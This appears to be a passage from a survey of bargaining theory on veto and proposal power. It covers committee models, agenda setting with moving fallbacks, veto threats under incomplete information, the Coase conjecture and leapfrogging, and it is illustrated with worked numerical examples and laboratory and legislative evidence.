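| How often the veto holder is picked to propose | Its share if failure destroys 5% of the money | Its share if failure destroys 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| One round in ten | 54% | 14% |
| One round in three | 84% | 43% |
| Always | 100% | 100% |

With equal chances of proposing, the veto holder expects 84 percent when delay reduces the value of a deal only slightly, and its share approaches 100 percent as that loss approaches zero. Nunnari describes the same limit in stating Winter's result. When delay causes a large loss, the veto holder does better to accept a mediocre offer than to wait for its own turn to propose.

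A party that has a veto and never proposes gets nothing. Diermeier and Fong (2008), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, credit the general result to Diermeier and Myerson. The other members all need this party's consent, but they don't bid against each other for it because they make their offers one at a time. Suppose the veto holder expects to get $20 by waiting a round, and waiting reduces the value of that money by 5 percent. The current proposer then needs to offer only $19. The next proposer can reason in the same way, so waiting is worth less than $20, and the argument repeats until the offer reaches zero.

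Proposers bid against each other if the veto holder can compare their offers before choosing one, as in the ultimatum game with several proposers. A veto holder who cannot propose can therefore win almost everything if the rival offers arrive together, or nothing if they arrive in turn.

Winter also looked for ways to protect the other members and calculated their effects for the Security Council. One way is to set a deadline. Suppose each member of the committee of three is equally likely to propose, and the money stays intact until the deadline, when it all disappears. Whoever proposes in the final round can take everything, so each member expects a third. The veto holder expects 44 percent with two rounds and 54 percent with three. Another way is to add members without a veto. If the committee has five members, needs three votes including the veto holder's, and loses 5 percent of the money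 after each failed proposal, the veto holder's share falls from 84 to 72 percent.

### When a veto is worth more than the right to propose

Some measures of power leave out proposals. Diermeier and Myerson (1994), in *Bargaining*, use the Shapley value, which averages what each party contributes over every order in which the parties could join a coalition. It assumes no particular proposer and no loss from delay. Suppose a law needs the consent of two chambers, so that each has half the power. If one chamber lets a committee chair block bills, three parties must consent and each has a third of the power, so the chamber and its chair together have two-thirds. Diermeier and Myerson conclude that chambers have a reason to create such vetoes even if this blocks some good laws, as long as there is a second chamber or president to take power from.

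*Proposal Rights and Political Power* (Kalandrakis 2004) argues that measures like this put too much weight on votes. It proves that in a model with random proposers and losses from delay, like the one above, any division of the money can be an equilibrium under any voting rule, if the members' chances of proposing are set to produce it. In one example with three members, a single member's vote decides everything, and that member loses less from delay than the other two. It still gets only a ninth of the money, because it proposes in only about 3 percent of rounds.

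McCarty (2000), in *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining*, lets both rights vary across members. Each member has some chance of proposing in any round, and a veto that a certain number of opposing votes can override. Bargaining may go on indefinitely, and members discount what they get later. According to Wikisum's *McCarty*, another set of student notes, a veto is useful only to members patient enough to use it, while the right to propose is most valuable when the other members are impatient. The two rights usually strengthen each other, but vetoes stop mattering when the distribution of proposal rights is extreme.

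In the committee of three, the veto holder gets more when members are patient, meaning that delay destroys little of the money's value to them. Suppose the veto holder has a 10 percent chance of proposing in each round and each of the others has a 45 percent chance. If a failed proposal destroys 5 percent of the money, the veto holder expects 54 percent and each of the others 23 percent, so the veto is worth more than the others' much greater chance of proposing. If a failed proposal destroys half the money, the veto holder expects only 14 percent and each of the others 43 percent.

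A veto also loses value when a proposer can get around it. McCarty found that two members with identical veto rights may have to compete for one place in a winning coalition, which eliminates their advantage. This can happen to a senator, whose opposition a majority can outvote, but not to a party whose consent is strictly necessary, such as a permanent member of the Security Council.

Experiments support part of this theory. Sung (2007), in *Dissertation abstract*, used Winter's framework to compare committees that lost 50 percent of the money after each failed proposal with committees that lost 5 percent. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, report that a veto substantially increased the proposer's power, and that members without one were much more willing to compromise than veto holders. In the equilibrium above, the first proposal always passes, but the committees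 in the experiments took longer to agree when one member had a veto, and reached less consensus, so some of the money was lost. In a related study of bargaining games, Sung (2007), in *Experimental Economic Approaches on Trade Negotiations*, found that the weaker players tried to collude against the veto holders, without much success.

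## Several rounds of proposals and a fallback that moves

A tax law normally stays in force until the legislature replaces it. Each successful proposal therefore becomes the fallback for the next one, so a setter may value a proposal partly for the fallback it creates. Whether this makes the setter more powerful depends on who must consent and on whether the bargaining has a known end.

### Majorities that go in a circle

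Majority preferences can cycle even when every member of a group has a consistent ranking. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies, a setter and three voters.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
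| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

Two of the three voters prefer *y* to *z*, two prefer *x* to *y*, and two prefer *w* to *x*. Yet all three prefer *z* to *w*. The fallback is *z*, the setter's least favorite policy.

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed how a setter can exploit such a circle if voters think only about the current vote. The setter proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and each proposal beats the one before it. All the voters like the final policy less than the one they started with.

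Voters who know the whole list in advance can see that if *x* passes in the second round, *w* will beat it in the third. Two of them prefer *y* to *w*, so they reject *x*, and the outcome is *y*. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found in 1984 that when voters are this far-sighted, a setter with a fixed list can get only policies that beat the fallback, or that beat something that beats the fallback. Here *x* qualifies because it beats *y*, which beats *z*, but *w* does not because it beats only *x*. The setter can get *x* by listing *x* first and *y* second. Two of the voters prefer *x* to *y*, and they accept *x* because they know that if they refuse it, *y* will beat *z*.

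Ali and colleagues change one thing. Their setter chooses each proposal after seeing how the last vote went, and cannot commit itself to a plan. With three rounds, it gets *w*. The reasoning starts from the last round:

- **Round three.** If *z* is still in place, the setter proposes *y*, which passes with the votes of voters 2 and 3. If *y* is in place, *x* passes, and if *x* is in place, *w* passes.
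- **Round two.** If *z* is still in place, refusing again would lead to *y*. The setter proposes *y* now, which would lead to *x* in the last round, and voters 1 and 2 agree because they prefer *x* to *y*. If *y* is already in place, refusing leads to *x* and accepting *x* leads to *w*, so voters 1 and 3 accept.
- **Round one.** Refusing *y* therefore leads to *x* in the end, and accepting it leads to *w*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they vote yes.

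The setter makes the same three proposals as McKelvey's setter, and voters 1 and 3 approve each one knowing the final outcome. Both prefer *z* to that outcome, and together they could keep *z* by refusing three times. But voter 3 would approve a proposal in the last round to get *y*. Voter 1, expecting this, would approve one a round earlier to get *x*, so refusing the first proposal would not keep *z*.

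The setter does not need a bad fallback in this example. Every voter prefers *z*, voter 1's favorite policy, to the outcome. Directive power comes from the voters' disagreement about what should replace a fallback they find tolerable, whereas in the single-round model it came from how much the vetoer disliked the fallback.

### What the setter needs

Ali and colleagues call a problem *manipulable* if, for every policy except the setter's favorite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. Their general result assumes that the number of policies is finite and that nobody is indifferent between any two of them. If the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of policies (for example, three rounds for four policies), the setter gets its favorite policy from every starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable.

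To show what happens when the condition fails, they change the majority's preferences so that *x* beats every other policy. The setter then gets *x* and nothing better, however many rounds there are. It would do better with a binding list of *w* and then *y*, because a majority would accept *w* to avoid *y*. Without such a list, voters can safely refuse *w*, because they know the setter prefers *x* to *y* and will propose *x* next.

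Manipulability also fails when all the policies lie on a line and the setter wants more than the median voter does. Suppose the school board wants 90 and has passed a budget of 60 over a fallback of 20. The median voter, whose ideal is 40, will refuse anything above 60, so more rounds don't help the board. The setter likewise can't improve on any other policy between the median voter's ideal point and its own.

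When policies vary along three or more dimensions, manipulability holds for almost every arrangement of ideal points, even if the voters largely agree and the setter wants something far away. With two dimensions, it fails whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points enclose. A setter can therefore gain by bundling issues. It can even gain by adding an issue on which the fallback already suits it, because the extra dimension gives it more ways to build a majority.

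Repeated proposals help the setter especially when the issue is how to divide money. Suppose a setter has $10, three voters have $30 each, and a proposal needs two of the three votes. In each of three rounds, the setter can take one voter's $30 with the consent of the other two, and so end up with all $100. The voters can foresee this, but if they refuse the first proposal, the setter can still take everything from two of them in the remaining two rounds. Those two expect to end up with nothing either way, so by the usual convention for ties they vote yes.

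If a proposal needs *q* votes out of *n*, the setter can strip *n* − *q* voters in each round, so it needs *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. A two-thirds majority rule takes three rounds, and a rule requiring nine votes out of ten takes ten. Under unanimity, *n* − *q* is zero, so the setter can't strip anyone.

The result therefore requires that no voter has a veto. If voter 1 had one in the four-policy example, *z* would stay in place, because voter 1 prefers no other policy to it. The result also requires that voters cannot make binding agreements, since voters 1 and 3 could keep *z* if each could trust the other to keep refusing. Ali and colleagues do not settle how much voting blocs would weaken the setter. Legislatures have parties, so this leaves a large gap between the theorem and a claim about actual committee chairs.

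### Why the setter wants a deadline

A known last round is also essential. Ali and colleagues work out the four-policy example under rules from Anesi and Seidmann (2014), where bargaining ends only when the setter proposes no change or loses a vote.

| Rounds available | Outcome starting from *z* | Outcome starting from *y* |
|---|---|---|
| One | *y* | *x* |
| Two | *x* | *w* |
| Three or more, with a known end | *w* | *w* |
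| No fixed end | *y* | *y* |

Suppose *y* is the current policy and the number of rounds has no fixed limit. If *x* passes, the setter will then propose *w*, and *w* will pass. Voters 2 and 3 prefer *y* to *w*, so they reject *x*. A deadline would let the setter commit to stopping at *x*. With only one round left, the voters would know that *x* was final, and voters 1 and 2 would pass it.

In general, an extra round before a deadline never hurts the setter, and no deadline is never better for it than a single round. A setter without a natural deadline may therefore want to create one. Ali and colleagues suggest that it could stir up a crisis or tie its proposal to something that has a deadline, such as raising the debt ceiling.

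Diermeier and Fong had already found that unlimited reconsideration restrains a setter. In their example, a setter and two voters divide ten indivisible units in every period, and a proposal needs the support of the setter and one voter. The current division gives the setter 3, the first voter 3 and the second voter 4. If the group could decide only once, the setter would propose 7, 3 and 0, and the first voter, who loses nothing, would accept.

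If the setter can reopen the matter, the first voter refuses any division that leaves the second voter with nothing. The second voter would then have nothing to lose by agreeing to a division of 10, 0 and 0, which would take away the first voter's 3 units. The first voter therefore has a selfish reason to defend the second voter's share, and the setter has to settle for 4, 3 and 3.

A deadline would remove this protection. With two rounds and ties going to the setter, the setter would get all ten units. The second voter would expect to lose everything in the last round, and so would have no reason to refuse in the first.

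Diermeier and Fong conclude that a setter has more power over decisions that nobody can revisit, such as joining a currency union or invading a country, than over taxes and pensions. They acknowledge that their main results depend critically on indivisible units. Duggan and Ma (2017) report in *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games* that a 2010 model by Kalandrakis, with a perfectly divisible dollar, has an equilibrium in which a permanent setter takes the whole dollar from the second period onward, even without a deadline. The freedom to reopen decisions can therefore restrain a setter, but does not always do so.

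### A veto holder whose share only rises

A veto protects its holder from being stripped in this way. When the fallback moves, a veto can also help its holder take from others. Bargaining in Winter's model stopped at the first agreement, but Nunnari studies a committee of three that divides a fixed sum in every period, forever. Each member has a one-in-three chance of making the period's proposal, which passes if the veto holder and one other member consent. If it fails, the previous period's division applies again.

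Suppose the sum is 60, and the veto holder has 20, Ann 40 and Bob nothing. If the veto holder proposes, it will seek Bob's vote, because Bob will accept less than Ann. Bob will want compensation for letting the veto holder's share grow, because he may be the proposer tomorrow. He could then leave the veto holder with 20 and take Ann's 40 for himself, and any increase in the veto holder's share today reduces what he could take. If Bob cared only about today, he would accept a share of zero, and the veto holder would take all 60.

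In Nunnari's equilibrium, the compensation is a fixed fraction of what the richer ordinary member has. Let δ be the weight that members give to the next period relative to the current one. Bob then demands

δ / (3 − 2δ) × Ann's share.

With δ at 0.5 the fraction is a quarter, so Bob gets 10, Ann gets nothing and the veto holder gets 50. The next time the veto holder proposes, Ann will accept just 2.5, a quarter of Bob's 10, so the veto holder seeks her vote instead of Bob's. If an ordinary member proposes in between, that member leaves the veto holder's share unchanged and takes everything else. The veto holder's share therefore cannot fall.

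| δ | Veto holder's share after its first proposal | After its second | After its third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| 0.95 | 25.5 | 30.2 | 34.2 |

Whatever the starting division, the veto holder's share eventually gets arbitrarily close to 60. If members care about the future at all, the share never reaches 60, and the more patient they are, the more slowly it approaches it. A veto holder who sometimes gets to propose therefore gradually gains something close to full directive power.

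The veto holder will even accept a cut to get this process started. Suppose all three members have 20 and δ is 0.75. If Ann proposes 50 for herself, 10 for the veto holder and nothing for Bob, the veto holder agrees. It loses 10 now, but Bob is left with nothing, so it can later win his vote by offering him little.

A veto holder that proposes less often raises its share more slowly, because it has fewer chances to do so and gains less each time. With δ at 0.75 and Ann holding 40, Bob demands 20 if the veto holder proposes a third of the time, but 23 if it proposes a tenth of the time, because he is then more likely to get a turn. If the veto holder never proposes, its share stays where it began. In one-off bargaining, such a veto holder got nothing because it had no existing share to fall back on.

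Nunnari tested the theory between November 2012 and February 2013 with 96 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego. Committees of three divided 60 tokens, worth $2, in each round, starting from a random division. All three members wrote a proposal, and the computer picked one for the vote. After each round, a die roll decided whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was three in four in the "patient" committees and one in two in the others, so students in the patient committees had more reason to care about later rounds.

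The veto holder's average share rose over the rounds, and rose faster in the less patient committees, as the theory predicts. Once the veto holder had at least 40 tokens, it kept at least that much in the next round 98 percent of the time in patient committees and 97 percent in less patient ones. No other kind of division lasted nearly as well. When veto holders proposed, they took tokens from the richer ordinary member and gave some of them to the poorer one, as expected.

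In the equilibrium, a division that gives all three members a substantial share should disappear at once, but in the laboratory such divisions often persisted. When everyone had at least 15 tokens, the next division also gave everyone at least 15 tokens 80 percent of the time in patient committees and 55 percent of the time in the others. Most games were also short, with an expected length of four rounds in the patient committees and two in the others. The experiment is good evidence that the veto holder's share drifts upward, but it can't show whether the veto holder would end up with nearly everything.

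### When the others protect each other

Ann and Bob lose in Nunnari's equilibrium because each will help take away the other's share. Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, analyze nearly the same game but predict a different outcome when the ordinary members are patient and start with large enough shares. Those members refuse to be played off against each other, and the veto holder never gets everything.

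The disagreement is mostly about which equilibrium to expect. A game that goes on forever can have many equilibria, and Nunnari finds others in which all three members keep a share when δ is above 0.68. He gives two main reasons for expecting the veto holder to win. If δ is below 0.6, no other division is stable in any equilibrium. For more patient members, he rules out equilibria in which a tiny change in the current division causes a jump in what members can expect, or in which proposers choose inconsistently among the same options.

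Sethi and Verriest apply a different test, called *coalition-proofness*. Roughly, it rejects an equilibrium if some group of players could do better by switching together to a plan they would all want to keep. Ann and Bob, with 20 each, are such a group if both expect to lose nearly everything by competing for the veto holder's favor. Neither has to make a binding promise, because whoever betrayed the other would later face the veto holder alone.

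An earlier abstract by Sethi and Verriest describes the result as a "permanent blocking coalition". The coalition is easier to sustain if the initial division is more equal, and it is possible only if the veto holder's chance of proposing is above some threshold. This threshold is counterintuitive, but it exists because Ann and Bob each gain from betraying the other mainly by getting to propose later and taking what the other has. If the veto holder nearly always proposes, they are unlikely to get that opportunity, so staying in the coalition is worth more.

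A powerful veto holder may therefore benefit from giving up some of its right to propose. Sethi and Verriest give the example of a monarch who lets the nobility and the bourgeoisie set more of the agenda, which gives them a reason to compete with each other. In Nunnari's equilibrium, by contrast, the veto holder always gains faster by proposing more often. But that equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist when members are very patient and the veto holder proposes more than half the time, which is where the two theories differ most.

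Sethi and Verriest report that their results fit existing experimental data better than earlier models do. In Nunnari's laboratory experiment, shared divisions survived, especially when committee members were patient, as one would expect if ordinary members protect each other. A taste for fairness could produce the same pattern, but the students' votes give that explanation only limited support. Students were more likely to accept a proposal that gave them more, but generosity to the other member did not make them more likely to accept.

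### Holding back because of tomorrow's fallback

A setter who faces a single vetoer on a line has a different reason to think ahead. The setter's power comes from the vetoer's dissatisfaction with the fallback, and a successful proposal may reduce that power. Suppose the setter wants 100, the vetoer is at 50 and the fallback is 40. The setter can get 60 today. If they meet again tomorrow with 60 as the fallback, the outcome stays at 60, because the vetoer now accepts only proposals from 40 to 60.

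Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, ask what happens if an election may replace either party before the second decision. The table applies their reasoning to this example.

| In power tomorrow | Tomorrow's outcome if the setter leaves 40 in place | Tomorrow's outcome if it takes 60 today |
|---|---|---|
| Same setter, vetoer at 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Same setter, vetoer at 70 | 100 | 80 |
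| Same setter, vetoer at 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Setter who wants 0, vetoer at 30 | 20 | 0 |

If the setter expects a friendlier vetoer tomorrow, at 70, it will lose a point then for every point it gains today. It will wait if tomorrow's decision matters more to it, for instance because that policy will last longer. It may also hold back if it expects its opponents to control both positions tomorrow. A vetoer at 30 dislikes 60 enough to accept 0 instead, so an opposing setter could move the policy from 60 to 0. The setter should move quickly if it expects deadlock, because whatever it wins today will then stay in place.

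Politicians sometimes reason like this. In 1969 the British Labour government tried to limit the powers of the House of Lords. Left-wing members of its party, led by Michael Foot, helped defeat the reform because they wanted to abolish the chamber and feared that improving it would help it survive. In 2009 an American environmental coalition opposed a climate bill partly because it might make the public think the problem was solved. These cases show that people have such worries, but not how often the worries change what a setter proposes.

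Buisseret and Bernhardt also predict that setters will push hardest at the start of a term, when the next chance to change policy is a long way off. Between 1974 and 2013, members of the US Congress introduced half of all bills in the first seven months of each two-year session. This is only weak support for the prediction, because a bill introduced late also has less time to pass.

In the main version of the model, the setter looks ahead but the vetoer doesn't. A vetoer that also considers the fallback in later rounds may refuse a proposal it prefers today, or accept one it dislikes.

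### When repetition changes nothing

All of these results depend on a fallback that moves, several voters, or a change in who holds power. Duggan and Ma's model keeps the fallback fixed. An accepted proposal ends the matter, but after a refusal the same setter can propose again without limit. The chance to propose again never hurts this setter. If policies have three or more dimensions, a majority decides and the voters are very patient, the setter typically gets close to its ideal point. Each voter accepts something worse than the fallback because it fears that the next proposal would be even worse and would pass with other voters' support. Diermeier and Fong's setter had no deadline either, so its freedom to reopen a decision that had already passed is what restrained it.

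A single vetoer has no such fear, because nothing can pass without its consent. In *Rethinking Political Bargaining*, Primo (2002) studies one proposer who can make any number of proposals, an arrangement he considers typical of American politics. He finds that the outcome is the same as in Romer and Rosenthal's single vote, however many periods there are and however patient the parties are.

With a setter at 80, a vetoer at 50 and a fallback of 40, a single round gives 60. The setter can't get more by proposing again, since the vetoer can keep 40 forever. The vetoer might refuse 60 in the hope of an offer of 55 next year, but until then it gets 40, which is 10 points from what it wants. If this year matters as much to it as all later years together, waiting for 55 is as bad as being 7.5 points away throughout, so it would accept 57.5 today. But the setter can make the same calculation next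 year and offer 57.5 instead of 55. That makes waiting less attractive, so the vetoer would accept 58.75 today, and the argument repeats until the offer is back at 60.

If the vetoer is more patient, reaching the same point takes more steps. The argument holds only if the setter knows the vetoer's position and the fallback stays at 40 whatever the setter does. If the setter were unsure of the vetoer's position, a refusal could persuade the setter to offer more.

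## Uncertainty, refusal and haggling

A setter who knows what the vetoer will accept never makes a proposal that fails, but voters sometimes reject budgets and presidents sometimes veto bills. Most explanations for these failures drop the assumption of full information, as Cameron and McCarty do in their survey of the subject.

### Gambling on the vetoer's preferences

In one of their examples, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the fallback is 0 and the setter wants 100. The vetoer's ideal point is either 25 or 60, and only the vetoer knows which. A tough vetoer, at 25, accepts nothing above 50. A moderate one, at 60, would accept 100, because 0 is further from what it wants.

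The setter can propose 50, which either vetoer would accept, or demand 100 and risk a refusal. Let π be the chance that the vetoer is tough. Proposing 50 leaves the setter 50 points from its ideal for certain. Demanding 100 leaves it 100 points away if the vetoer is tough and gives it everything if not, so on average it ends up 100π points away. The gamble is worth taking only if

100π ≤ 50,

which means that the chance of facing the tough vetoer is at most one half. If that chance is 30 percent, the setter demands 100, and 30 percent of the time the fallback takes effect, even though both sides would have preferred 40.

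A setter who wants less has less to gain from the gamble. A setter who wants 80 gambles only if π is below three-eighths, one who wants 60 only if π is below one-sixth, and one who wants 50 or less never needs to gamble. Refusals should therefore be more common when the two sides are further apart. The Sandy board's request, which lost narrowly, may have been such a gamble.

The moderate vetoer benefits from the setter's doubt. If π is 0.6, the setter makes the safe proposal of 50, which is only 10 points from the moderate vetoer's ideal. A setter who knew the vetoer was moderate would have proposed 100. The moderate vetoer therefore has a reason to pretend to be tough.

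### What a second offer changes

When Barack Obama vetoed a bill in 2016, he told Congress he would sign it if they revised it to address his concerns. Suppose the setter can make one more offer after a refusal, unless the talks break down first. A breakdown happens with probability ρ and leaves the fallback in place.

An obvious plan is to demand 100 and, if the vetoer refuses, offer 50. But this works only if the moderate vetoer accepts the first demand. Accepting leaves it 40 points from its ideal. Refusing leaves it 10 points away if the second offer arrives and 60 points away if the talks break down. It accepts only if

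40 ≤ 10(1 − ρ) + 60ρ,

which means that ρ must be at least 0.6. If a breakdown is less likely than that, the moderate vetoer refuses a proposal it prefers to the fallback, in order to look tough. A refusal would then no longer show that the vetoer really was tough, so the setter would have less reason to soften its demand.

The setter can still separate the two vetoers by asking for less at first. If a moderate vetoer expects an offer of 50 next, the most it will accept now is 70 + 50ρ.

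| Chance that talks break down after a refusal | Highest first demand the moderate vetoer accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 90 |
| 0.6 or more | 100 |

A setter that can make a second offer can therefore gain from the risk that bargaining will break down before it does so. If π is 0.4, a setter with only one offer ends up 40 points from its ideal on average. With a second offer and a breakdown risk of 0.6, it ends up 32 points away.

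In earlier work, Cameron linked the risk of breakdown to a bill's importance. Congress is likely to drop a minor bill after a veto, but powerful backers will keep an important one alive. A president who vetoes an important bill therefore runs little risk of losing it, so vetoes of important bills should be more common. They should become rarer at the end of a legislative session, when a veto can no longer influence a next offer. Cameron and McCarty report substantial support for the model in data on postwar vetoes, although they are partly reviewing their own work.

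### Threats made before the proposal

Presidents often threaten a veto before Congress has settled on a bill. Game theorists call such a statement *cheap talk* because it carries no penalty and does not bind the speaker. If the vetoer can only be at 25 or 60, the setter learns nothing from a threat. The moderate vetoer, at 60, would rather get 50 than 100, so it makes the same threat as the tough one at 25.

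In 1989 Steven Matthews showed that threats can still convey some information. Cameron and McCarty explain that this requires a third possibility, a vetoer who prefers the setter's ideal point to a compromise. Suppose the vetoer has a 30 percent chance of being at 25, a 20 percent chance of being at 60, and a 50 percent chance of being at 90.

If nobody speaks, the setter demands 100, because only a vetoer at 25 would refuse. If the vetoer can speak first, a vetoer at 90 offers to cooperate, because a threat might bring a proposal of 50, which it likes less than 100. A vetoer at either of the other two positions threatens a veto. After a threat, the chance that the vetoer is at 25 rises from 30 to 60 percent, so the setter proposes 50, which a vetoer at either position accepts. The setter also gains, because the outcome's average distance from its ideal falls from 30 points to 25.

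The vetoer at 60 is bluffing, since it would have accepted 100. The setter knows that some threats are bluffs but cannot tell which. More detailed speeches would not help, because a moderate vetoer would copy whatever a tougher one said. Cameron and McCarty report that data on presidents' threats from Truman to Clinton strongly support the model.

### Refusals aimed at the next issue or at the public

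A refusal on one issue can change what the setter proposes on another. McCarty modeled this in 1997 with two successive bills and a president whose ideal point is the same on both. Suppose the moderate vetoer at 60 expects a demand for 100 on each of two equally important bills. If the vetoer accepts the first, the setter learns that it is moderate and demands 100 again, so the vetoer ends up 40 points from its ideal on each bill, or 80 in total. If the vetoer refuses and the setter concludes that it is tough, the vetoer does better, ending up 60 points away on the first bill but only 10 on the second, or 70 in total.

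The setter can prevent this by demanding only 90 on the first bill. By accepting, the moderate vetoer then loses 30 points now and 40 later, which is no worse than refusing. On the last bill the vetoer has no reputation to protect, so the setter can demand 100.

McCarty concluded that Congress should accommodate a president most at the start of a term, but only if the two sides are far enough apart for a tough reputation to be useful. He tested this with a measure of how often members of Congress voted with the president. This support declined over time when different parties controlled the two branches, but not when one party controlled both.

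In these models the setter always wants its proposal accepted. Groseclose and McCarty (2000) consider a Congress that sometimes wants a veto. Congress knows the president's views, but voters do not. It passes a bill the president will sign if he is moderate, but if he is extreme, it passes one he will veto so that voters learn how far his views are from theirs.

This strategy makes sense only under fairly narrow conditions. Congress must care less about the policy, relative to public opinion, than the president does, or it would prefer a bill that both sides could accept. But if this difference is too large, voters can't infer anything from the bill. Congress also gains most when voters wrongly believe that the president shares their views. Groseclose and McCarty found that presidents' approval ratings fell after vetoes, as the model predicts.

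Another test is whether vetoes come as a surprise. John Gilmour reasoned that a veto should surprise Congress if it results from a misjudgment, but not if Congress set out to provoke it. He found that newspapers had predicted most vetoes, and took this as evidence for the blame explanation. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Congress may have wrongly gambled that a widely reported threat was a bluff.

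### The Coase conjecture

The haggling example allowed only two offers. A setter who can keep making offers until the vetoer accepts faces a problem that the economist Ronald Coase described in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good.

Suppose some buyers would pay $100 and others only $40. The seller would like to charge $100 until the keen buyers have bought, then cut the price to $40 for the rest. But the keen buyers expect the cut and will wait for it if it is coming soon, so the seller ends up charging everyone about $40. Coase conjectured that a monopolist in this position could not charge more than the competitive price. Game theorists later proved a version for bargaining between one seller and one buyer, in which a patient buyer pays only the least that the seller thinks the item might be worth to the buyer.

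*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) examines whether the same thing happens to a setter. In an example that fits the paper's model, the fallback is 0, the setter wants 100 and the vetoer is at either 40 or 70. The vetoer at 40 accepts up to 80, and the one at 70 would accept 100 in a single vote. Suppose the setter demands 100, expecting the vetoer at 70 to agree. If the vetoer refused, the setter would conclude that it was at 40 and drop to 80. But the vetoer at 70 also prefers 80 to 100, so if it is patient it refuses and waits.

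A setter whose offers only come down gets no more on average than if it had offered 80 at the start, even if it is 90 percent sure that the vetoer is at 70. When the setter instead knows the vetoer's position, further offers change nothing, as Primo found.

The setter can lose far more if the vetoer might be anywhere on the line, including at 0, where it would refuse any increase. In one equilibrium, the setter lowers its demand in small, quick steps, and the vetoer waits until the demand is close to its own ideal point. A vetoer at 50 would have to accept 100 from a setter who knew its position, but in this equilibrium it gets about 50. Hiding its preferences therefore removes nearly all of the setter's power.

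A setter may even choose this outcome voluntarily. Kartik and colleagues let the setter commit to a menu of proposals, from which the vetoer picks one or refuses them all. They call this delegation, because the setter leaves part of the choice to the vetoer. Suppose the menu contains everything from 0 to 100, and the setter removes the options between 40 and 60. A vetoer at 45 would then take 40, which hurts the setter, and a vetoer at 55 would take 60, which helps it. If lower ideal points are more likely than higher ones all along the line, removing options hurts the setter on balance. Its best menu then includes everything between the fallback and its own ideal point.

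A setter offers the vetoer a wider choice when the setter is more averse to risk or thinks the vetoer is likely to disagree with it. Kartik and colleagues give a possible example from 2007, when Congress passed a war funding bill with a deadline for withdrawing American troops from Iraq. President Bush vetoed it, and Congress lacked the votes to override him. The law that followed replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress that gave him more discretion.

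### Leapfrogging

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner also found that the setter can recover its power through what they call *leapfrogging*. The setter starts with a low offer meant for the tougher vetoer, instead of starting high and coming down.

When the vetoer may be at either 40 or 70, the setter first proposes slightly less than 40. A vetoer at 40 accepts, since the proposal is almost exactly what it wants. A vetoer at 70 refuses, because the proposal is at least 30 points from its ideal and waiting for 100 is no worse. The setter infers from the refusal that the vetoer is at 70 and demands 100 from then on. It has no reason to soften this demand, because a vetoer at 40, the only one that would refuse 100, would have accepted the first proposal. The vetoer at 70 therefore accepts 100.

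| The setter's approach | Outcome with a vetoer at 40 | Outcome with a vetoer at 70 | Average if the setter is 90% sure of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single demand for 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Offers that only come down | about 80 | about 80 | about 80 |
| Leapfrogging | about 40 | 100 | about 94 |

Leapfrogging is better for the setter than coming down if the probability that the vetoer is at 70 exceeds two-thirds. If the setter is nearly certain that the vetoer is at 70, it may demand 100 first and leapfrog only if the vetoer refuses.

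The method would be useless to Coase's monopolist, because a buyer who would pay $100 never turns down a price of $40 in order to pay more later. A vetoer, however, dislikes getting too little as well as too much, so it can turn down a low proposal.

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner prove a similar result for many possible ideal points. Under certain conditions on preferences, there is an equilibrium in which a patient setter does about as well as if it could commit in advance to every future offer. But the equilibrium in which the setter loses most of its power may also exist. They suggest that "norms" determine which equilibrium people follow. If both sides expect the setter to keep compromising, the right to propose again can leave it worse off than a single vote would.

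### Revised proposals and the number of votes needed

The same analysis covers a committee that decides by simple majority, with the median member as the vetoer, as long as the setter learns only whether its proposal passed.

Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, varies the number of votes a proposal needs. A setter has two chances to pass a proposal. The voters know whether conditions are good or bad, which determines how much they want to spend, but the setter does not.

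Suppose one yes vote is enough, and the keenest voter wants 60 in good times and 25 in bad times. If the first proposal fails, the setter concludes that times are bad and proposes 50. In good times, the voter likes 70 as much as 50, so the setter can get 70 on its first try. The Coase conjecture fails here because the revised proposal would give the voter less than the 60 it wants.

Requiring more votes can help the setter. Suppose a second voter also wants 60 in good times, but only 10 in bad times. If both must agree, the revised proposal can be no higher than 20. In good times, 20 would be 40 points too low for both voters, which is no better than 100, so they accept 100 at once. The setter gets 30 points more in good times than it would with one vote required, and 30 points less in bad times, so it gains if good times are likely enough. Requiring both votes appears to protect voters,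 but it can raise average spending because it makes the revised proposal worse for those who want more.

Evdokimov suggests that school budgets may therefore be higher in states that require a 60 percent majority. They may also be higher in New York, where a board can try again after a defeat, than in New Jersey, where a contingency plan takes effect after the first defeat. These are predictions rather than findings. When a proposal needs at least two votes, the model has many equilibria, because the setter can draw different conclusions from how each person voted.

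### Staying hard to read and committing to refuse

The setter's power therefore depends both on its exclusive right to propose and on knowing what the vetoer will accept. The setter also usually gains from being able to stop making offers. A vetoer can weaken the setter by hiding its preferences or by committing to refuse.

Kartik and colleagues illustrate the value of secrecy with a salesperson who earns more commission on better products and decides which ones to show. If customers reveal exactly what they want, the salesperson shows each of them a single product, chosen to suit the salesperson. If they reveal nothing, they may see a range that includes the product they like best. Every customer does at least as well when all of them keep their preferences secret as when all of them reveal everything.

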